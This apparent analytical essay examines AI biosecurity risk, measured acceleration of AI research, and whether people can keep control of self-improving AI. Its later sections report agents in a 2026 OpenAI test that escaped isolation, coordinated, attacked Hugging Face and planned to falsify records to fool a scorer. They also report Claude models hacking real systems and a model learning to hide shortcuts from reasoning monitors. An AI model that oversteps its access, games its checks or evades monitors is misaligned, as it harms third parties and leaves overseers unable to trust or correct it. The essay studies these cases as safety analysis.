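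SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, thinks people rely too much on the argument that tacit knowledge is a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term lumps together abilities of very different difficulty. Some expert judgement takes years to develop, usually with help from experienced colleagues, and they accept that it is a real barrier for novices. But basic laboratory competence is much easier to acquire, so they conclude that inexperience is weak protection.

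This reply narrows the sceptics' argument but does not refute it. An attacker who needed expert judgement would still face a serious obstacle, and outsiders cannot easily tell how often an attacker would need it. Jia and colleagues also left the effect of AI to a later article.

Their evidence can even support a different kind of scepticism. They mention that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022 alone. If basic competence is that common and attacks are still extremely rare, something else must be preventing them, perhaps the need for expert judgement, the difficulty of getting materials or, as Amodei suspects, the fact that very few capable people want to attack. An AI that taught only basic skills would not change any of these much. It would matter more if it could do the job of an experienced colleague, which is why Amodei worries about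 AI patiently helping someone over weeks or months.

### The failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon, is the best-known historical case. It had money, private premises and members with scientific training, and it spent several years trying to make biological weapons. As far as investigators could establish, its attempts to use them killed nobody.

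The cult's organisation was part of the problem. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig et al., 2011), a CNAS study that drew on interviews with imprisoned members, found that the cult's strict hierarchy made weapons programmes easy to start and fund but distorted how members developed and assessed them. A follower who has to please a leader will find it hard to report that something isn't working. Secrecy made it harder to get advice or honest criticism from outside. The members had degrees but no experience of this particular work, and they had no experienced team to learn from.

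The chemical programme had the same hierarchy and secrecy, yet it did kill people, so poor organisation can't be the whole explanation. Biology was probably the harder field for the group. This is good evidence that money and a science degree are not enough to make an effective biological weapon.

The cult is only one case, and it operated decades before anyone could ask an AI for help. A capable AI might have given members the criticism they could not get from each other, although they would still have had to act on it and do the work themselves. The cult kept going after repeated failures, and the police did not stop it until after the subway attack. A more competent group with as much time might have done better.

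### Whether evolution limits the damage

Jetelina and Dillavou also argue that biology limits how dangerous a disease can be. They say viruses tend to be either very deadly or very contagious, but not both, because a virus that kills its host cannot spread widely from that host. Ebola can kill up to 90 per cent of the people it infects, but it spreads only through close contact. Measles is the most contagious virus known, but it kills a much smaller share. Anyone trying to engineer a virus with both properties would be working against this trade-off.

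They allow for exceptions, writing that the trade-off "isn't impossible to get around" but that going against biology is very hard. Smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the people who caught it and still spread around the world, so the trade-off was never absolute. It also comes from natural selection, which favours whatever spreads, and people with other aims might not be bound by it in the same way. Moulange's comparison with engineered materials rests on the same idea. Neither side has shown how far anyone could depart from the natural pattern.

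A disease does not need to be both highly lethal and highly contagious to do enormous harm. One that killed 1 per cent of a billion infected people would cause ten million deaths, far more than the 5,000 caused by one that killed half of 10,000. The evolutionary argument is therefore more useful against predictions of human extinction than against the fear of a severe pandemic. It also counts against predictions of the most extreme catastrophes, such as those that meet Grey and Segerie's threshold of harm to a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

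### Hype and the motives behind the warnings

Anthropic's disclosure of five cases of suspected misuse made some of these disagreements public. Honigsbaum reports that the virologist Kristian Andersen called many of the examples "just basic research" with frightening names. Andersen worried that companies could decide for themselves which research is dangerous and shut it down. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, judged the net effect of chatbots on current biosecurity risk to be "modest". Both are experts, and their views deserve considerable weight. Endy was explicitly judging the present, so his view is compatible with serious concern about the next few years.

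Another virologist, Angela Rasmussen, accused "AI people" of promoting imaginary bioweapons to evade regulation and keep anyone from examining the safety of their own products. Honigsbaum also mentions the suspicion that the warnings are clever marketing, since a product that could destroy the world must be very powerful. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, thinks that apocalyptic stories help the laboratories recruit, according to Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026).

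The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the field's name was itself a marketing term, which John McCarthy and colleagues used in the 1950s to unite a varied set of projects and appeal to a funder. In her view, the label still makes unrelated technologies look like one thing. This is a useful warning against treating success in one field as proof of ability in another, but a model's ability to attack computers or advise on biology does not depend on its label.

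The companies do have reasons to exaggerate, and they made some of these warnings while preparing to sell shares to the public. That motive doesn't show how large the dangers are, but it is a good reason to look for other evidence. It matters most for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as Pachocki's reference to internal results or Anthropic's account of users it would not identify. It matters much less for the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim was a separate company, or for an argument like Good's, which dates from the 1960s and is open to anyone to examine.

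Rasmussen's version also fits awkwardly with the companies' recent requests for binding rules, although critics call some of those requests regulatory capture, an attempt to write rules that suit the companies. Not all the warnings come from people who profit from them. Coxon resigned from Anthropic to speak out, which makes him more credible about what his colleagues believed, but he could be sincere and still be wrong about the future. The companies also have a motive to play down the danger, because a business that wants to continue needs it to look manageable, so a reader who discounts their warnings should also discount their reassurances.

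### The harms that may go neglected

Even a true warning could draw attention away from other problems. Sinha (*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, 2026) wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public discussion of AI that September, as they had seemed to do about once a year since a well-known open letter called for a pause in 2023. El Louadi, following the technology critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, goes further and calls the fear of extinction an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of power. On this view, a few companies control most of the computing power, and fear of superintelligence lets them present themselves as the only ones who can keep everyone safe.

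El Louadi separates observable risks, such as bias, lost jobs and concentrated power, from speculative ones, and wants governments to deal with the observable ones first. But one of the observable risks, "300M+ jobs at risk", is itself a forecast of jobs that AI might affect, not a count of jobs lost. Waiting for observable harm is also sensible only when people can recover from the first disaster, so it works reasonably well for a biased hiring program but very badly for a pandemic.

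The companies do not neglect cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for them, and Claims Journal reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage. Doubts about extinction do not make the threat less urgent. As a law professor at the University of Georgia argues in 凤凰网's article, the most extreme scenarios may be uncertain, but AI acting on its own could still worsen cyberattacks and surveillance, and scepticism is no argument against regulation.

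The charge is stronger for concentrated power. Company frameworks mostly limit what a model can do, and contain much less about how much power its developer should have. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could give one company or state a sudden lead, so concentrated power is also a reason to worry about self-improvement, even if the two compete for attention. But rules that focus only on keeping AI under control could fail to address concentrated power.

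## Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

A feedback loop in AI research begins, weakly, as soon as AI helps people finish the next model sooner, even if AI can't yet run a laboratory alone. The leading companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and most of these figures rose steeply in 2026. But they mostly count code, hours and tasks rather than progress, which is much harder to measure.

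### What the companies report

As of May 2026, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added about eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

The share of code written by AI depends on what counts as code. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within six months, and he later said that this had come true at Anthropic. The AI safety group Redwood Research doubted his claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Anthropic has since explained that its leaders' estimates included scripts and experimental code, whereas the June figure covered only code that went into its products and main systems.

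Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude leads. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This measure is more relevant than a count of code, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the estimate does not show whether the work Claude led was the most important or the easiest.

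OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and that the median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. OpenAI calculated the first figure by adding up its agents' running time and dividing it into eight-hour days, so a day spent on a dead end counts as much as one spent solving a problem. This makes it a measure of running time, although Kahn described it as research output.

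People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning accounts for very little of what the agents write. People had to step in at least once on more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days under direction. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

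Chan and colleagues quote a Google statement that AI plays some part in nearly all its researchers' work on code, technical design and research ideas, though how much varies by task. Yet Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress by October.

Whether any of this counts as recursive self-improvement depends partly on how people define the term. In an informal note published in July by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), two economists pointed out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or research done without people. AI could meet the loosest definition by contributing to every new model, even if progress were no faster than before.

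### Why more code need not mean faster progress

When only part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole can get, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 16 weeks, half of it spent writing code. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes nine weeks, an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times. If AI makes the coding 40 times faster, the project still takes just over eight weeks, a speed-up of about 1.95 times. The overall speed-up could never exceed 2 times, however fast the coding became, because the other work would still take eight weeks.

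The example is somewhat too pessimistic, because people can change how they work when code becomes quick to write. A researcher might test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which one to test. But Anthropic has already run into the limit that Amdahl's law describes. Its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

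Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the additional code is for exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs, and nobody would have written it by hand. This work may be useful, but it does not speed up development of the next model eightfold.

Staff estimates are lower. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because software developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) was similarly doubtful about another staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample and how it framed its questions.

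Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how fast AI is improving, because research also depends on computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would require about ten times the productivity gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough, and suggests that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model would put the figure at around eight. A fourfold gain would therefore be nearly enough to double the pace of AI progress by Redwood's estimate, but far too little by Anthropic's.

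### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 trying to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic directly. Its staff reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far on whether AI research is speeding itself up.

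METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

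The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

A faster pace may have causes other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, then by that estimate it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

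So far, AI speeds up AI research mainly by helping researchers. According to the website Globaia, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. Anthropic had also sounded more certain in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI had considerably sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2 and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

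The gap between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically significant, but it could matter a lot for a rule that takes effect at 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. That reading no longer fits once the graph includes the unreleased models that METR had access to.

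METR's estimate makes it likely that AI is already speeding up AI research in at least one company, but it doesn't show that this will lead to further speed-ups. A company could double its pace of research and then stay at that pace. For the loop to produce an intelligence explosion, its gains have to outweigh four frictions.

### Diminishing returns

Research usually gets harder as people find the easier improvements. A fully automated workforce could make progress accelerate despite this only if the returns to research effort are above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) provides the main estimates of these returns. It compares past gains in efficiency with growth in the number of people who had published papers in each of three areas of AI research, and its central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9.

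These estimates favour acceleration, but not by much. In a note, Chan and colleagues give 90 per cent credible intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues use the averages to calculate how fast progress could become after full automation. In the growth model described earlier, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 make the growth rate rise in proportion to A^0.39, so each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

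The result is very sensitive to the returns. The table shows the result for different values of λ, with β and the length of the first doubling held fixed.

| Returns to research effort | Time until progress is ten times as fast | How much more efficient the software must be by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 years | 8 billion times |
| 1.2 | 2 years 7 months | 90,000 times |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues' average) | 17 months | 370 times |
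| 1.9 | 9 months | 13 times |

With returns of 1.9, tenfold acceleration needs only a modest improvement in software. With returns of 1.1, the model still produces tenfold acceleration, but only after software becomes billions of times more efficient on the same computers, and progress might well hit a physical limit before then. Returns slightly above 1 therefore do not guarantee an explosion in practice, though they do in the model.

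The calculation assumes that AI does all the research, that the returns stay constant, and that neither computing power nor data limits progress. It also treats each gain in efficiency as a proportional gain in research labour. The result is probably too slow because the calculation starts from today's pace, and a company that had just automated all its research would presumably start from a faster one.

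The estimates could be too high or too low. They come from years when companies were also rapidly increasing their computing power. Some software improvements only help at a large scale, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from bigger computers. If so, the returns to research would be lower than estimated if the stock of computers stayed the same. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which have become very important. Counting authors is also a crude measure of research labour, because advances in one field often depend on people in another.

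### Computing power and data

Automated researchers still need computers to test their ideas. If a company gets a hundred times more researchers but no more computing power, each has a hundredth as much for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether extra labour can make up for this. That depends on how easily a company can substitute labour for computing power. If this is easy, for example because researchers can plan experiments that need less computing power, research can keep accelerating on the same computers. Otherwise, computing power eventually limits the pace of research, however many researchers there are.

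Their two models lead to opposite conclusions. In the baseline model, labour substitutes well for computing power. In the other, useful experiments have to be about as large as the leading companies' training runs, and labour substitutes poorly, so software alone could not drive an explosion. Chan and colleagues say that more efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves, because the algorithms would make the experiments and the leading models' training more efficient in the same proportion.

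It is unclear which model fits better. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might improve these predictions. But a method can work well in a small test and fail in a large one. Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when its agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, their result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

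OpenAI provides indirect evidence that computing power is scarce. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the share of its training computers assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent within a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. OpenAI also reported that its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but it had more computers than before, so AI agents cannot account for all of the increase.

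Data could be a separate limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. AI companies have partly overcome this limit in mathematics and programming by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that work. Much of AI research suits this method, because an agent can change some code, run it and measure the result.

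### Tasks that resist automation

Amdahl's law applies to the whole research process as well as to coding, so even a small share of tasks that AI doesn't speed up can limit the overall gain. If people keep a tenth of the work and do it no faster than now, research can run at most ten times as fast. To go a hundred times as fast, AI would have to take over more than 99 per cent of the work.

Choosing what to work on is probably one of these tasks. Anthropic tested a narrow form of this judgement using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, given the outcome of the session, then picked the better of Claude's suggestion and the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64 per cent by April.

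Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when researchers did badly. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. So Claude was getting better at catching researchers' mistakes, but the results were not evidence that it could replace their judgement.

The agents' very good results on the supervision problem fit the same pattern, because people had chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such score to aim at, and expert reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers.

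Anthropic argues that this gap may matter less than it seems, because most AI progress is incremental. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Fundamental new ideas, such as the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. If that is right, a few people directing a great many agents could still speed up research a lot, but the speedup would be limited for as long as those people had to read the results before choosing what to do next.

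Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and colleagues (2026), who found that despite these bottlenecks, automation could in principle produce explosive growth if it spread fast enough through both software and hardware research. Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or for how long, so the finding shows only that such growth is possible.

### Steps that take time

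Some work can't go faster with more researchers. The clearest example is a training run. If each new system needs its own run, the time between generations can't be shorter than the run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much this would slow an intelligence explosion.

Companies can work around long training times in two ways. They can keep improving an existing model with further training and better tools, as they already do between major releases, or they can use more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability in less time. Both help only up to a point. A company may also prefer to use an efficiency gain to train a better model in the same amount of time, particularly if its rivals are doing so.

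If METR is right, this friction does not seem to have prevented the pace at Anthropic from doubling. It could matter much more at ten times the old pace, when waiting for a training run would take up a larger share of the time between advances.

### How near the threshold is

Cunningham and eight other economists tried to combine these effects in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026). They define "self-sustaining acceleration" as the point at which AI is enough to make progress accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training. Chan and colleagues, relying on this work, conclude that AI had not reached that point but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

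It is hard to put a date on "approaching". Two of the economists describe their estimates in the note for METR as a very loose first draft. The most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is also the most important part of the loop. They discuss several ways in which an acceleration could fizzle out, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They therefore cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which is a weaker claim than expecting one.

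METR later found that the pace had doubled, but this does not show that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the definition requires acceleration without any growth in computing power or staff. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

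### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers took the possibility seriously even before most of this evidence existed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including some at leading AI companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from assistant to independent developer, but they disagreed about what would happen next and how soon. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies.

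The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Most of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part. They found some participants by searching for papers on self-improvement and others through personal contacts and recommendations, so people already interested in the subject were probably overrepresented. The split between company and university researchers could arise because company researchers see unreleased models, because they have chosen to work for organisations that expect rapid progress, or both.

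METR's report has since led many people to shorten their forecasts, according to Mowshowitz. He thinks progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, and that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

METR's finding is a sensible reason to revise a forecast, but a date based on it depends heavily on one company and an estimate with a wide margin of error. If the true acceleration were 1.3 instead of 2, much of the reason for the revision would disappear.

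Another method is to extrapolate from Anthropic's own figures. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. However, the rise from 1 to 26 per cent covers only a few months, and Claude presumably took over the easier tasks first. The remaining work could take much longer to automate than the trend suggests.

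Some people who follow AI research closely have recently underestimated how much it is speeding up. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. These underestimates are a reason to distrust confident predictions that the acceleration is about to stop, but they do little to show whether it will level off at three times the old pace or continue to thirty times.

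### Measurements that would settle it

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI that does research. These figures and a consistent measure of how fast algorithms become more efficient would allow much better estimates of the returns to research effort than counts of published authors do.

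Companies could record how often methods discovered in small experiments still work in the largest AI systems, which would help to decide between Whitfill and Wu's two models. If most do, a company could make a great deal of progress without more computers, but if few do, computing power will probably limit the acceleration. Companies could also log how long each project waits for a person's decision, for computers or for a training run to finish, and whether those delays grow as AI takes over the rest of the work.

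To measure how much AI contributes to its research, a company could randomly assign similar projects to teams with its newest model and teams with an older one, then compare how much each project improved the final AI system, not how much code the teams wrote. This would be expensive, and competing companies may not want to give half their researchers an older model. But even a small trial would be more informative than asking staff to imagine working without AI.

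The most decisive measurement would track the pace of progress over several years, in both public and unreleased models, and control for growth in staff and computing power. If progress kept accelerating at more than one company while those inputs stayed roughly constant, self-sustaining acceleration would be hard to deny. If progress slowed whenever the supply of new computers did, self-improvement would still depend on hardware that AI cannot yet produce quickly. Companies would have to give outside evaluators access to the figures and let them publish enough for others to check the result.

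## Whether people can keep control of AI that builds its successors

Fast self-improvement is far more dangerous if AI systems are misaligned and people cannot tell, because a hidden fault could pass through several generations before anyone found it. If people noticed that a system had unwanted aims, they could correct it before it helped to build the next one. If each new system did what its developers intended, a company that doubled its pace of research would mostly get useful systems sooner, although society would have less time to adapt and the company might gain too much power.

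Two sets of incidents in 2026 provide some of the best evidence on both points. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real computer systems during tests and left long records of their actions and reasoning.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. It ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products so that it could measure their full abilities.

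Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet, found one another and began to cooperate. Within a week, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test.

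The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained login credentials for the company's messaging system. They later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was.

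The agents didn't need the attack even to cheat. They had worked out the hidden text within hours, but they had read about the test online and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted their answers and passed.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. Some expressed ethical doubts but rarely acted on them. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. A few agents refused to take part. Another wanted to email the owner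 of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would manipulate a real person.

No agent tried to alert a human, and a search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered it. Many agents intended to alter the records of their own actions to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents intended to deceive people, though they could not rule out stronger cases.

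Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Some of the cheating had earned rewards, so OpenAI had probably encouraged the behaviour by accident.

OpenAI also had monitoring that might have stopped the attack but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident. Still, it suggests that people missed the attack partly because they were not monitoring the tests, and not because the agents had become impossible to monitor.

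Cotra said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that the incident might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get".

### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. In each case, Anthropic had asked the model to attack a fictional target in a simulation and told it that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

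In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements as sincere and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment.

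Anthropic later withdrew that judgement. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but what it did was not meaningfully different. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The assessment also found recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

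The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised the internet was real. This may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran the situation. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has studied it in less depth.

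Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. It has asked METR to investigate independently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, reported a separate incident in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

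### Persistence and the wish to escape

An agent that breaks rules to finish a task may stop once it has finished, or once someone convinces it that the task is impossible. An agent that wants to be free of human control would have a reason to resist control whatever its task was. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence of agents breaking rules to finish tasks, but very little evidence of agents wanting to be free of human control.

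The behaviour was still misalignment. Lehane defines misalignment as pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries, and says that it requires neither consciousness nor malice. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes an assessment that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had used unwanted means to complete its tasks and was not pursuing a hidden goal. Transformer objects that researchers have worried about this failure for decades. If a much more powerful system with the same tendency were told to solve the climate crisis, it might consider getting rid of the people who cause it.

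Some of the Hugging Face agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn something about the scorer. This partly fits the old argument that an AI with almost any goal will find it useful to gain resources. But the agents were gathering resources to pass a test, and OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because it had trained its models to work together in other settings.

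Persistence alone could cause trouble in self-improvement. Suppose a company asks an AI to build a successor that passes a set of alignment tests. If the AI treats those tests as the Hugging Face agents treated ExploitGym, it may look for a way to make the successor pass, whether or not the successor is aligned. It could do this without wanting freedom or having any plan for the future. An AI that did want to escape would be more dangerous, because it would have a reason to pass its aims on to its successor and to hide them even when nobody was testing it.

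### Why developers read a model's reasoning

Much of what investigators know about the agents' motives comes from their chain of thought, the written reasoning that a current model usually produces before it acts or answers. Developers can read this reasoning, or have another AI read it, for signs that the model intends to misbehave.

Monitoring a model's reasoning can work even if the monitor is weaker than the model it checks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks. Reading the stronger model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and final answers. If that remains true, people might be able to use an older model they trust more to help supervise each new generation.

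Pachocki explains that a model's reasoning might be honest because developers reward the model for the result it reaches. If they never reward or punish the reasoning itself, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from users mainly because it feared that showing the reasoning would eventually create pressure to make it look better.

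Baker and colleagues had warned that training against a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its cheating, and an accident at Google later showed how. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty had partly taught the model to keep quiet, so a developer who relied on its reasoning would have trusted it more for a bad reason. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

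Researchers had expected this method to have limits. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a group from several companies and institutes called it a unique but imperfect opportunity. Guan, Wang and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the method might stop working if training changed or AI systems kept getting larger.

Pachocki now says that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring models' written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Models are getting better at manipulating this reasoning or doing without it. They also increasingly mix it with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Pachocki hopes researchers can slow this decline, or make up for it by examining activity inside the model directly. But he expects a lack of confidence in monitoring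 to increasingly hold back AI progress in general.

The Mythos 5 incident revealed another weakness in relying on a model's written reasoning, which in this case was plentiful but misleading. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the incident, the monitor flagged about half of the model's actions without the written reasoning, but only about 1 per cent with it.

The method still has some value. Many of the Hugging Face agents wrote openly that they were cheating or going beyond their instructions, and OpenAI's monitors recognised this when it ran them on the records afterwards. But developers can learn much less from a model that writes nothing suspicious than from one that admits to misbehaving, and they would have to rely on that weaker evidence to trust a model to build its successor.

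### Evidence that alignment is improving

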